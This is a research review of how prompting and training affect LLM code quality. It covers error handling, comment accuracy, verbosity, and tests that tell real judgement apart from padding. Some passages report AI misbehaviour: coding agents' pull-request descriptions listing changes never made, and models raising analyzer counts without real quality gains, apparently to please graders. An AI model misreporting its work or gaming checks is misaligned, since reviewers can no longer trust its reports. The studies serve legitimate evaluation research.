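| Model | Programs that passed: no instruction / error handling | Exception-handling statements per 10 lines: no instruction / error handling |
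|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.8% / 42.9% | 0.01 / 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% / 71.6% | 0.13 / 1.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% / 69.3% | 0.07 / 1.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.4% / 47.5% | 0.04 / 1.12 |

RobuNFR measures reliability by the density of exception-handling statements, and every model's score on this metric became at least 12 times as high. For two of the models, the number of programs that passed the tests also fell by more than a third. The largest relative fall was 39%, for Haiku on a version of MBPP with more tests.

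One failed program was supposed to return `True` if three sides form a right-angled triangle and `False` otherwise. The task description gave sides of 1, 2 and 3 as an example that should return `False`. The model added a check that raised a `ValueError` if the sides couldn't form any triangle. Since 1 + 2 is not greater than 3, the function raised an error on that example. Lin and colleagues warn that failures like this may lower pass rates unfairly. That concern is reasonable when a task doesn't specify how to handle impossible input, but the example in this task showed that the function should return `False`.

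All ten instructions asked for "multiple", "various" or otherwise varied techniques, which encourages unnecessary handlers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about asking for a lot of error handling than about asking for reliable code. GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points, so a large loss was not inevitable even with these old models.

Lin and colleagues also asked models to improve the error handling of programs the models had already written. The average pass rate on MBPP across six model versions fell from 71.6% to 61.0%.

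Prompting only for readability also changed error handling in some models. In Haiku's MBPP solutions, exception-handling statements rose from 0.04 to 0.23 per 10 lines, while the pass rate fell from 72.4% to 61.6%. Someone who only counted handlers could mistake the increase for transfer from readability to reliability. The study does not establish whether the new handlers caused the failures.

### Tests that trigger the failure

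A test must cause the error to show whether a handler works. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 handlers from four Android apps written in Java. Models wrote replacements for the developers' handlers, and the researchers put each replacement into its app and ran tests designed to trigger the exception, with 174 tests in all.

CatchAll is the researchers' own system for writing handlers. It gives a language model a list of exceptions that the relevant library calls may raise, the chain of function calls around the code, and a pattern drawn from similar handlers in other projects. The table compares it with three other methods, all using GPT-4o. The last two columns come from a larger set of 1,000 handlers. They measure agreement with the original developer, first on the exception type and then on how to handle it, such as by logging the error or retrying.

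| Method | Passed the tests | Same exception type | Agreement on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the code alone | 13% | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| KPC | 9% | 41.1% | 18.2% |
| RepoCoder | 25% | 40.2% | 48.0% |
| CatchAll | 29% | 53.6% | 60.1% |

KPC, the method from Ren and colleagues' 2023 study, chose the right exception slightly more often than the simple prompt did but passed fewer tests, because it always re-raised the exception instead of recovering. RepoCoder, which searches the rest of the project for relevant code, did almost as well as CatchAll, trailing it by four handlers out of 100.

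The most useful part of CatchAll was its list of exceptions. Without it, only 9% of the handlers passed. As in Ren and colleagues' study, the model wrote better handlers when the prompt specified what could fail. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current agents can search for some of this information themselves.

A handler can match the developer's and still be wrong. In one example, the WordPress app reads text from an editor component that may not exist. The simple prompt produced a blanket handler that only printed the error. CatchAll matched the developer by catching `RuntimeException` and getting the text another way. But `RuntimeException` covers most programming mistakes in Java, so this handler could also hide a bug. The benchmark also starts from places where a developer had already written a handler, so it does not test whether a model can tell where one is needed.

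### Forcing errors in function C

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to see how a program responds. For function C, which reads a report for a command-line tool, it could go as follows:

1. **Decide what should happen.** If the report is missing, the tool should stop with a failure status and a message that includes the path. The experimenter writes this down before looking at the handler.
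2. **Force the error.** The test asks for a file in an empty folder. For failures that are hard to arrange, such as a faulty disk, it can replace `open` with a stand-in that raises the right exception.
3. **Check what the function raises.** It should be `SystemExit`, Python's exception for ending a program, and not the original `FileNotFoundError`.
4. **Check what the tool prints or logs.** Run from the command line, it should print one line with the path and no technical trace.
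5. **Check what the function returns.** It should return nothing. An empty string would make a missing report look like an empty one.
6. **Check what is left behind.** There should be no new file at the path and no file still open. Testing the second point requires an error after the file has opened, for example while Python is reading it.
7. **Force a different error.** If the user lacks permission to read the file, `PermissionError` should pass through unchanged. A blanket handler would wrongly report that the file was missing.

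This test covers most of the checks for a missing file. It uses pytest, a testing tool that supplies the empty folder `tmp_path`:

```python
def test_missing_report(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "june.txt"
    with pytest.raises(SystemExit) as error:
        read_report(path)
    assert str(path) in str(error.value)
    assert not path.exists()
```

The list of failures to test should come from the task, not from the handlers in the code. Otherwise the tests will miss any needed handler that the program leaves out. If a model writes both the handler and the test, both may contain the same mistake. For example, if the model's test wrongly requires `get_port` to return 8080 after every failure, version B will pass.

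*Mutation testing* checks whether the tests are strict enough. The experimenter makes a small change to the handler and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests do not detect that change.

| Change to function C | Does the test above fail? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the handler | Yes | Python raises `FileNotFoundError` instead |
| Return an empty string | Yes | The function no longer raises `SystemExit` |
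| Remove the path from the message | Yes | The test looks for the path |
| Catch `Exception` instead of `FileNotFoundError` | No | A missing file gives the same result |

The last change turns C's handler into a blanket handler, and the test doesn't detect this. A second test with a permission error would catch it. A good set of tests doesn't need to detect changes that don't matter, such as rewording "Check the path and try again".

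### Are the comments true?

A comment needs to be true and should add something the code doesn't already make obvious. The table applies both checks to one comment from version B of the port function and two that a model might have written.

| Comment | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| "Check that config is a dictionary" | Yes | No, the next line shows this |
| "Raises TypeError if the port is not an integer" | No | It would be if it were true |
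| "Start-up has already validated the port" | Yes | Yes, it explains why the function needs no checks |

The second comment is wrong, though it looks right because version B contains a line that raises that error. The blanket handler catches the error before it reaches the caller. Running the function with a port of the wrong type exposes the mistake.

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) check comments automatically. A language model writes tests for the behavior a comment describes, and a failed test suggests that the comment is inaccurate. The model sometimes tests for behavior the comment doesn't describe, so someone still needs to look at the failures. *CASCADE* (2026) also generates tests to find mismatches between code and documentation.

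A comment can pass this check and still mislead if it accurately describes a bug. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) gave bug-fixing models comments that another model had generated from the faulty code. These comments described the faulty logic, and the models performed no better or slightly worse with them. The experimenter should therefore compare a comment with the task description as well as the code.

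Studies differ on how often models' comments are wrong. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that most problems were errors of meaning, often invented details. But Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) rated most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's documentation comments for new Java code as high quality.

In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), an automatic classifier labeled 15.05% of human comments as inconsistent with the code, compared with no more than 4% of the comments from any of six language models. Part of the gap may be due to outdated human comments, since people often change code without updating its comments, while the models' comments were generated from the current code. A comment that only paraphrases the code will rarely contradict it, so a low rate of inconsistency doesn't mean that the comments are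 useful.

False comments can affect later code as well as human readers. Pan and colleagues took correct comments from a stronger model and changed the algorithm's name or one important step. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without these comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. The other three models also lost most or all of the benefit of the correct comments.

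Agents also describe their changes in pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of these descriptions seriously mismatched the code. Some listed changes the agent never made, so a statement such as "added error handling" does not prove that the handler exists.

### Do the comments add anything?

Redundant comments are common in human code too. *Automated Inline Comment Smell Detection and Repair with Large Language Models* (Çağlar, Çağlar and Tüzün, 2025) cites a study of 2,447 comments from eight open-source projects, in which 44% had a fault. The most common fault was stating the obvious, and others included vague wording and commented-out code.

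The share of useful comments in models' code varies widely. Pan and colleagues separated comments that explain a choice from those that describe what the code does. Explanations made up 18.1% of the comments from Qwen3-235B and 40.7% of those from GPT-5.4 Nano, although the two models solved about the same proportion of problems. Descriptions can also be useful, for example when they briefly summarize complicated code.

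Wang and colleagues compared agents' patches with human ones and used a separate label for excessive documentation, which included comments on what had changed rather than why. A comment such as "now uses the new parser" may help reviewers of the change, but it is little use to readers who never saw the old version.

Language models do not yet reliably sort comments into these categories, at least on the evidence from Çağlar and colleagues. The best of the four models they tested, o3-mini, labelled 72% of comments correctly, but its average score across the categories was only 0.41 out of 1, so it did much worse on some types of comment than on others.

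For a small sample, the experimenter can check comments by hand, hiding each one and asking a programmer to explain the code beneath it. If the explanation includes everything in the comment, the comment is redundant. Docstrings need a different standard, because many of their readers want to use a function without reading its code.

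## What happens to unnamed quality dimensions when models are prompted or trained for quality?

Researchers have seldom checked what happens to unnamed quality dimensions. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's October 2026 review, 526 measured correctness, but only 70 measured a quality dimension beyond their target. The share was low for every kind of technique, including prompting (15 of 113 studies) and training (15 of 124). Kadam concludes that the side effects of most techniques are unknown.

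The review mentions a few side effects that researchers measured. WA-0CoT, a step-by-step prompt from research on secure code, made C programs larger and gave them more maintainability warnings. SysLLMatic, a system for speeding up programs, had effects on their cyclomatic complexity ranging from a 1% decrease to a 21% increase.

### Benchmarks that ask for the quality they score

RACE and NoFunEval are benchmarks for qualities other than correctness, but they are poorly suited to measuring unnamed dimensions because both state the requirement in the prompt. A RACE prompt specifies a naming style, code length, amount of commenting or number of modules, and the benchmark scores whether the model complied. A NoFunEval prompt provides existing code and names the quality to improve. As Kadam points out, this measures how well a model follows instructions about quality, not the quality of the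 code it writes by default.

In a transfer test on RACE, the benchmark's prompt would name the dimension that training left unnamed. Suppose an experimenter trains a model for efficiency and the model's comments then score higher. Because RACE's prompt includes an instruction about comments, the model may just have become better at following instructions.

Models can also fail to comply for reasons that have little to do with their usual code. When RACE combined five requirements, almost no model wrote a correct program that met them all, and models were less likely to follow requests that went against their usual style. NoFunEval scores some edits by their similarity to a reference edit, so a different but equally good improvement gets a low score.

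The security benchmark CWEval is more suitable because its prompts are written to avoid hinting at security, and it runs both functional and security tests on the finished program.

### Asking for quality in a single call

Kadam also ran an experiment that scored every technique on correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. The main part used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, and the 31- and 26-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 4. Each technique had the same number of model calls, and Kadam repeated every configuration three times.

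The simplest technique added an instruction that named the quality to improve. The table compares one call with and one without that instruction. The maintainability column shows how many issues the analyzer SonarQube found per thousand lines, so lower is better. The efficiency column uses the benchmark EvalPerf, which ranks programs by how many processor instructions they execute. The security column shows the percentage of CWEval programs that passed both kinds of test. Higher is better for efficiency and security.

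| Model | Maintainability issues, without / with | Efficiency score, without / with | Functional and secure, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 26.6 | 78.1 / 77.9 | 74.9% / 66.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 33.2 | 79.4 / 76.2 | 45.0% / 43.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 33.6 | 78.1 / 72.4 | 49.5% / 60.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 32.9 | 73.4 / 71.9 | 47.3% / 46.3% |

Counting only changes larger than the 95% margin of error, maintainability got worse on all four models, and efficiency fell on gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. Security fell on Claude Opus 5.5 and rose on Gemma 4 31B.

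The instruction named the dimensions that Kadam scored, so none of this is cross-dimension transfer. It still bears on whether transfer from a prompt is likely, because if an instruction does not reliably improve the quality it names, there is no improvement to transfer to other qualities.

The programs also became 9% to 14% longer and had 0.26 to 0.39 more maintainability issues each. Extra lines tend to lower the number of issues per thousand lines, so the added length cannot explain why that rate rose and may hide part of the increase.

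Prompting had little benefit in scores from a length-controlled judge. Kadam used Claude Opus 5.5 to score, from 1 to 5, the readability and maintainability of code written with either the quality instruction or a prompt that told the model to plan its program first. In eight comparisons with a plain prompt (two techniques on four models), the technique's code scored higher in three, by at most 0.14 points. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did not confirm these differences.

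The programs became longer and had more issues while the judge's score barely changed, as one would expect if the instruction strengthened a habit of writing more. This does not prove padding, since the programs may have needed some of the added lines. The maintainability tasks came from RACE and NoFunEval, so the plain prompts already contained a specific requirement. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a general request for quality to that requirement. The same request might have a larger effect on an ordinary task.

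### Improvements that come from extra attempts

The instruction looks better when the model has more than one attempt. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes several programs for the same task. The experimenter discards those that fail the public tests and keeps the one in which a set of analyzers finds the fewest problems.

With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 left 21.4 maintainability issues per thousand lines in a single attempt and 15.3 with four attempts. With the quality instruction and four attempts, it left 20.0. The improvement from 21.4 to 20.0 came from choosing among several programs, and the instruction made the results worse. Comparing only those two figures would make the instruction look helpful. The other three models show the same pattern.

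Apart from padding, a transfer test can also produce false positives when the altered model gets more calls than the untouched one, for instance because its prompt includes a round of review. Kadam found that planning, self-criticism, a second model acting as reviewer, and retrieval of style guides and secure examples seldom beat best-of-n with the same number of calls. On measures that the analyzers do not compute, best-of-four matched or beat each of these techniques in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

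### Repairing what the analyzer reports

An *analyzer loop* gives the model an analysis tool's findings and asks it to fix them. In Kadam's version, the model received up to three findings per round from Pylint and two security tools, with security problems first. Kadam kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and reduced the number of findings.

With four calls, the loop left 61% to 64% fewer analyzer-reported maintainability issues per thousand lines than a single plain attempt, and far fewer than best-of-four. The judge's assessment of the code's quality did not match the analyzers' results.

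| Model | Issues per thousand lines, best-of-four / loop | Judge's score, best-of-four / loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.3 / 7.8 | 4.73 / 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.8 / 11.3 | 3.92 / 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 / 10.2 | 4.48 / 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7 / 10.8 | 4.27 / 3.84 |

The loop's large advantage in analyzer findings didn't carry over to the judge's scores. On all four models, the judge scored the loop lower than the same number of calls spent on sampling, by more than the margin of error. Compared with a single plain attempt, the loop scored higher on three models, but on Gemma 4 26B its score fell from 3.96 to 3.84, also by more than the margin.

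Security shows a similar gap. With the loop, the share of programs with at least one reported security issue was 17 to 22 points lower than with best-of-four, but the share that passed CWEval's tests was at most 5 points higher, which is within the margin on every model. Security did not clearly improve on this independent measure, even though it was one of the loop's targets.

The loop had no efficiency target. Its EvalPerf score was 5.4 points below best-of-four on gpt-oss-120b and within the margin on the other models. On two benchmarks that measure running time, some results were better and others worse. These results show no sign of a general improvement that extends to efficiency, which the tools did not mention.

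### Prompts against verbose code

An experimenter can also ask a model to avoid padding. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that had to keep extending their own programs. The benchmark has 36 projects divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the hidden tests.

They measure wasteful code as

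verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code / all lines of code

The 137 rules flag wordy patterns, and a line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a program has 100 lines, of which 25 are flagged and 20 are duplicates, with 5 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 40 / 100, or 0.40. Adding 60 useless lines that match no rule and duplicate nothing would still dilute the score to 0.25.

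The agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for 473 open-source Python repositories. Only 18 of the repositories were above the agents' average. The comparison is somewhat biased against the agents, because the researchers based many of the verbosity rules on wordy code they had seen agents write. The rules may therefore miss more of the wordiness typical of human programmers. Verbosity can also be deliberate. The `transformers` library scored 0.45, largely because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

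Verbosity rose in about three quarters of the agents' projects. Most of this increase came from duplication, which nearly doubled, while the density of lines that matched a rule barely changed. The increase therefore provides little evidence about defensive boilerplate in particular.

Orlanski and colleagues then gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt with instructions to avoid unusual defensive checks and try/catch blocks, comments that a human would not write, heavy nesting and trivial wrappers.

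| Model | Average verbosity, plain / anti-slop | Checkpoints passing every test, plain / anti-slop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 / 0.31 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 10.7% / 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 14.8% / 9.2% |

Prompting reduced verbosity at the start of a project by up to 34.8%. Quality still generally declined afterwards, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the exception, as its code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

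For GPT-5.5, the number of checkpoints that passed every test fell from 29 to 18, possibly because the model left out necessary checks along with unnecessary ones. The benchmark tests how programs respond to errors, but the comparison of prompts reports only overall solve rates and the rate on core features, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

The anti-slop prompt lists almost everything that the verbosity score is meant to measure, so the lower score reflects compliance with the prompt rather than transfer, as on RACE. Any reduction in needless error handling that came from Anthropic's sample instruction against it would also be compliance, however useful that instruction is to a programmer.

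*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the source of the defensive programming prompt described earlier, measures success by whether a patch resolves the issue. Agents given eight different opening instructions resolved 305 of 500 issues, counting an issue as resolved if any of the eight succeeded. Different instructions evidently help with different issues. But because the figure is combined and measures only whether issues were resolved, it doesn't show how much any one instruction contributed or whether the added checks were needed.

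### Efficiency as the unnamed dimension

The nearest thing to a transfer test is the part of Kadam's experiment that trained the two Gemma models. It used three methods:

- *Fine-tuning* trained the model on programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings.
- *Preference training* showed it pairs of working programs and favoured the one with fewer findings.
- *Reinforcement learning* let the model write programs and rewarded those that passed their tests without any findings.

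The analyzers covered maintainability and security, so the training targeted both, but nothing in it rewarded efficiency. The efficiency score is also hard to raise by padding, since extra checks generally make a program execute more instructions. The table gives the efficiency score with one call per task.

| Training | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 74.3 |
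| Preference training | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 76.1 |

The margin of error is about 3.5 points for the larger model and 2.7 for the smaller. Preference training improved the larger model's efficiency by 7.6 points, the best candidate for real transfer in the experiment, but did not improve the smaller model's. The gain from reinforcement learning was within the margin for the larger model and almost exactly equal to it for the smaller.

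The results are no clearer with more calls. With four calls, no trained model differed from its untrained version by more than the margin. With eight and sixteen, the trained versions of Gemma 4 31B were ahead again by 2 to 11 points, partly because the untrained model's score fell from 80.8 with four calls to 73.7 with sixteen. Best-of-n keeps programs with few analyzer findings, and these programs are not necessarily fast.

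Reinforcement learning had larger effects on what it rewarded. With four calls, it left 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than best-of-four did on the untrained models. The judge's score rose by 0.17 on the smaller model and hardly changed on the larger. The share of programs with a reported security issue fell by 8.0 and 9.4 points, but security test results stayed within the margin on both models. Like the analyzer loop, reinforcement learning clearly improved the tools' own counts and had much less effect on other measures, but it did not lower the judge's score.

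Reinforcement learning also lowered the larger model's pass rate on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, from 96.1% to 86.7%, and raised the smaller model's from 89.2% to 95.3%. The fall may be specific to that benchmark, which the models had probably seen during their original training. On programming contests held after the models' training, no technique clearly changed correctness.

### Other evidence on unnamed dimensions

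The planning prompt is nearly a test of transfer through prompting, because it asks for a plan of the program's structure and is aimed only at correctness. With one call, it had no clear effect on CWEval's security tests for any of the four models. Efficiency fell by 2.6 points for gpt-oss-120b, rose by 2.9 for Gemma 4 26B, and stayed within the margin for the other two. Maintainability issues per thousand lines rose for all four, though the benchmark prompts for that dimension named maintainability.

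Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B and scored each on every dimension. All 22 techniques that targeted efficiency produced programs that ran faster than a single plain attempt. Of the 44 that targeted readability or security, only two did. This is fairly strong evidence that trying to improve readability or security does not usually make code faster. It is not conclusive, because the comparison uses one model and running times vary by about 12% between runs. When Kadam counted processor instructions instead, only 9 of the 22 efficiency techniques showed an improvement.

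Efficiency may be unusually hard to improve by transfer, since a faster program often needs a different algorithm. In a comparison of 13 models, those that solved more contest problems also tended to have fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.96) and pass more of CWEval's tests (0.95), but solving more problems was only weakly correlated with code efficiency (0.22).

Correctness, maintainability and security are closely correlated across models, as one would expect if models had a general ability to write good code, and padding cannot easily explain success on security tests. But the models differ in size, data and training, and their developers may have worked on each quality separately, so the correlations don't show that improving one quality causes the others to improve.

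In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the first training stage gave more weight to examples with good repairs, wide exploration and few steps. After this stage, the agents wrote smaller patches on all the benchmarks, although patch size was not part of the weighting. They also resolved more issues at the first attempt, 35.2% compared with 31.9% on the main benchmark. So training for other qualities does not always make code longer. The study did not score the readability or error handling of the smaller patches, which might have been more concise or might have left something out.

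No published study appears to have trained a model on one quality dimension, tested it on unnamed ones, and controlled for length. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length, even when a judge's scores were the training reward. This gap is serious because a study of chatbots found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the benefit of training on human preferences.

Kadam's training experiment rewarded maintainability, security and correctness together, not a single named dimension, and it left out reliability, which largely covers error handling. Lin and colleagues' prompts named only readability, but their study did not establish whether the programs needed the extra exception handling that some models wrote. It is still unclear whether training a model to write readable code makes it better at deciding where an exception handler belongs.

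## What would a transfer test need in order to rule out padding?

A sound transfer test has to score a model with better judgement above one that has only learned to write more. The design proposed below combines separately published methods, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. In the example, the experimenter trains a model on readability and leaves error handling as the unnamed dimension.

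### Training data, tasks and scoring

Readable training programs may contain many handlers, and the model could simply copy them, which would be ordinary learning from examples rather than transfer. The experimenter should therefore pick programs in which handlers are about as common as in the code the model writes before this training. Excluding every program with a handler would bias the test in the opposite direction, since the model might learn to leave handlers out.

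The test needs pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, as in ParanoiaEval. In one version a failure can occur and the program must handle it, while in the other the fact makes that failure impossible. No task in ParanoiaEval requires a precaution, so the experimenter must write versions in which a program without the handler violates its specification, and fix all the labels before any model writes code.

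A *hit* is a task that needs a handler and gets one that passes a fault-injection test. A *false alarm* is a task on which the model guards against the failure that the facts rule out. The scoring uses no LLM judge because a judge can give credit for terminology alone. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to treat its code as a scientific hypothesis and try to refute it. A judge with very consistent scores still gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the prompt's special terms.

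### Four sets of programs

The experimenter collects four sets of programs for the same tasks.

| Set | Model | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Untouched | None |
| Trained | Trained on readability | None |
| Padded | Untouched | Write longer and more defensive code |
| Concise | Trained on readability | Be concise |

Comparing the trained set with the baseline shows whether the model's error handling changed, but not why.

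The padded set shows what a habit of adding code can achieve by itself. The experimenter adjusts the strength of the instruction until the padded set has as many hits as the trained set, then compares their false alarms. If the trained set has clearly fewer, a general habit of adding handlers does not explain its gain. Unlike the neutral baseline for length control, this instruction can openly ask for defensive code, because unneeded handlers count as false alarms.

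Some evidence suggests that instructions of this sort change a model's habits more than its judgement. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. After allowing for the other factors, the type of prompt explained 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse, but only 8% of the variation in how well models told unsafe requests from safe ones. The study tested refusals rather than exception handlers, so the experimenter would still have to check that the same holds for the padded set.

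The concise set tests whether the gain depends on extra code. If the trained model keeps its additional hits while its programs shrink to the baseline's length, the extra length did not cause them. If the hits disappear, the result is harder to interpret, because a model told to do less may also skip necessary work.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents bug reports about code that was already fixed, and others about code with an inadequate fix. When told to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or leave the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unnecessary edits to 19.5% of the fixed programs, down from 35.0%. But it also edited only 18.7% of the programs that still needed work, down from 29.3%. The prompt made the agent edit less often without making it better at recognizing broken code. A fifth set, from the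 untouched model with the instruction to be concise, would show the effect of the instruction alone.

### Controls for the training or the prompt

Telling a model to write more may poorly imitate a habit it acquires in training. A stronger control would train another copy of the model solely to write longer code. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) did something similar with chatbots by rewarding length alone. On one of its datasets, factors other than length accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward from the usual training on human preferences.

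Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to what it is meant to teach. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, therefore compared a model trained on real examples of errors with one trained on a scrambled placebo. For readability, the experimenter could train a second copy of the model on pairs of programs in which the "more readable" one is chosen at random. Any gain that this copy shares with the model trained on real labels did not come from learning about readability.

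If the intervention is a prompt, the placebo should be a prompt of the same length. İşcan compared the full scientific prompt with a placebo containing general programming advice and with a version that kept only the headings. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, wrote eight programs per problem. At least one program solved the problem in 34.8% of cases with no added prompt, 56.7% with the full prompt, 56.7% with the headings alone and about 54% with the placebo. Without the placebo and headings-only results, the full prompt's 22-point gain would have looked like an effect of the scientific method.

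### Hits and false alarms

Suppose 100 tasks need a handler and 100 do not. Before training, the model writes one on 50 of the tasks that need it and 20 of those that don't. The table compares this baseline with two possible results of training.

| | Untouched model | After training: padding | After training: better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers on tasks that need one (hits) | 50 | 80 | 80 |
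| Handlers on tasks that don't (false alarms) | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Total handlers | 70 | 130 | 100 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 |

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate distinguishes better judgement from padding. Both models gained 30 hits, but the padding model also gained 30 false alarms, while the model with better judgement gained none. Their hit rates alone are the same, and the padding model scores higher on a raw count of handlers, with 130 against 100.

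*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses the same reasoning to study when language models apply a user's preferences. It treats a rise in both hits and false alarms as a sign of bias towards applying them, and a fall in hits with a rise in false alarms as a sign that the model has become worse at telling when they apply.

With 100 tasks of each kind, the margin of error on the 30-point improvement is about 17 points if the results on different tasks are independent, so the test could detect this improvement but would probably miss a 10-point one. Because both models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task may be more precise.

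### What d′ adds

The last row of the table comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it. Imagine that each task gives the model an impression of risk, and that it writes a handler whenever the impression passes some threshold. Tasks that need a handler tend to seem riskier, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′, pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in standard deviations:

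d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. The untouched model's d′ is 0 + 0.84 = 0.84. Padding leaves d′ at 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 because it lowers the threshold without moving the groups further apart. Better judgement does move them further apart, which raises d′ to 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of tasks before calculating the rates.

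The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can mislead when a model starts with very few handlers. At a hit rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the difference is only 4 points, but d′ is also about 0.84. If the model lowered its threshold until the rates reached 50% and 20%, the difference would rise to 30 points, but d′ would stay the same because the model's judgement had not improved.

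However, d′ has this advantage only if the impressions are equally spread in both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all of them. With equal spreads, a graph of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) has a slope of 1, but the models' slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84.

Suppose the slope for handlers is 0.6 and the untouched model again starts with a 50% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. Lowering its threshold until the false-alarm rate is 50% would reduce d′ from 0.84 to 0.51. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 5% would increase d′ to 1.16, although the model would write only about 32 of the 100 needed handlers. An instruction to be concise could therefore look like an improvement in judgement when it had only raised the threshold.

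The experimenter can avoid relying on the formula by giving the untouched model several instructions, from very concise to very defensive, and plotting its hit rate against its false-alarm rate for each. If the trained model's hit rate is above this curve at the same false-alarm rate, a different threshold alone does not explain its result.

### Dimensions that padding cannot improve

The test should also include unnamed dimensions on which padding has no effect or lowers the score, such as efficiency, small edits and the removal of obsolete code.

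To measure small edits, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 working Python functions and inserted one or two small bugs into each. The smallest repair is therefore known, because it just reverses the change. They split the code into tokens and calculated

excess edit = distance from the broken code to the model's repair − distance from the broken code to the smallest repair

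Each distance is the number of tokens that have to change, divided by the length of the longer program. If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, that repair scores 0.01. A model that makes the same replacement and adds 60 tokens of checks scores 61/160, or 0.38, so its excess is 0.37. In one real case, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation. Both repairs passed the same tests. Among 530 of the most excessive repairs, 64.2% added broad checks, validation or fallbacks.

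The measure ignores comments, so an experimenter would have to count those separately. The measure also has to exclude repairs that fail the tests, or a model could get an excellent score by changing nothing.

Prompting and training can both lead models to make smaller edits. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded working repairs and penalized excess edits. On bug types absent from its training, its excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a version rewarded only for correctness. Its code also gained less cognitive complexity, which the reward did not measure. This is weak evidence of transfer, though, because a smaller edit has less room for new branches.

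*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can remove obsolete code. Its benchmark, CanItDelete, contains 200 real changes that only delete code, and commenting the code out or putting it behind a condition doesn't count. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% of the tasks. In a separate analysis of successful patches by older models, 29% kept logic that the human developer had removed, adding a guard or bypass around it. A test for deletion would catch this kind of padding, which can pass ordinary tests.

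Ebrahimi and colleagues then added deletion examples to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.7% of the tokens. After this, the model left code it should have deleted in 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%. It edited the code correctly in only about half of the tasks that account for this improvement. In most of the rest it deleted too much, so part of the change came from the model deleting more code in general.

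The same training raised the model's success on SWE-bench Verified by 5.3 points, but its score rose only 1.4 points on one of two other editing benchmarks and did not improve on the other. The difference is probably because about three quarters of the SWE-bench tasks require a deletion. In a transfer test, the experimenter should check whether the unnamed tasks also require the named skill, as most SWE-bench tasks require deletion.

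A habit of writing less can improve scores on all three of these dimensions. A model that never wrote a handler would make small edits and run quickly. The experimenter therefore has to read these scores together with the hit rate.

### Does the model write handlers to please a grader?

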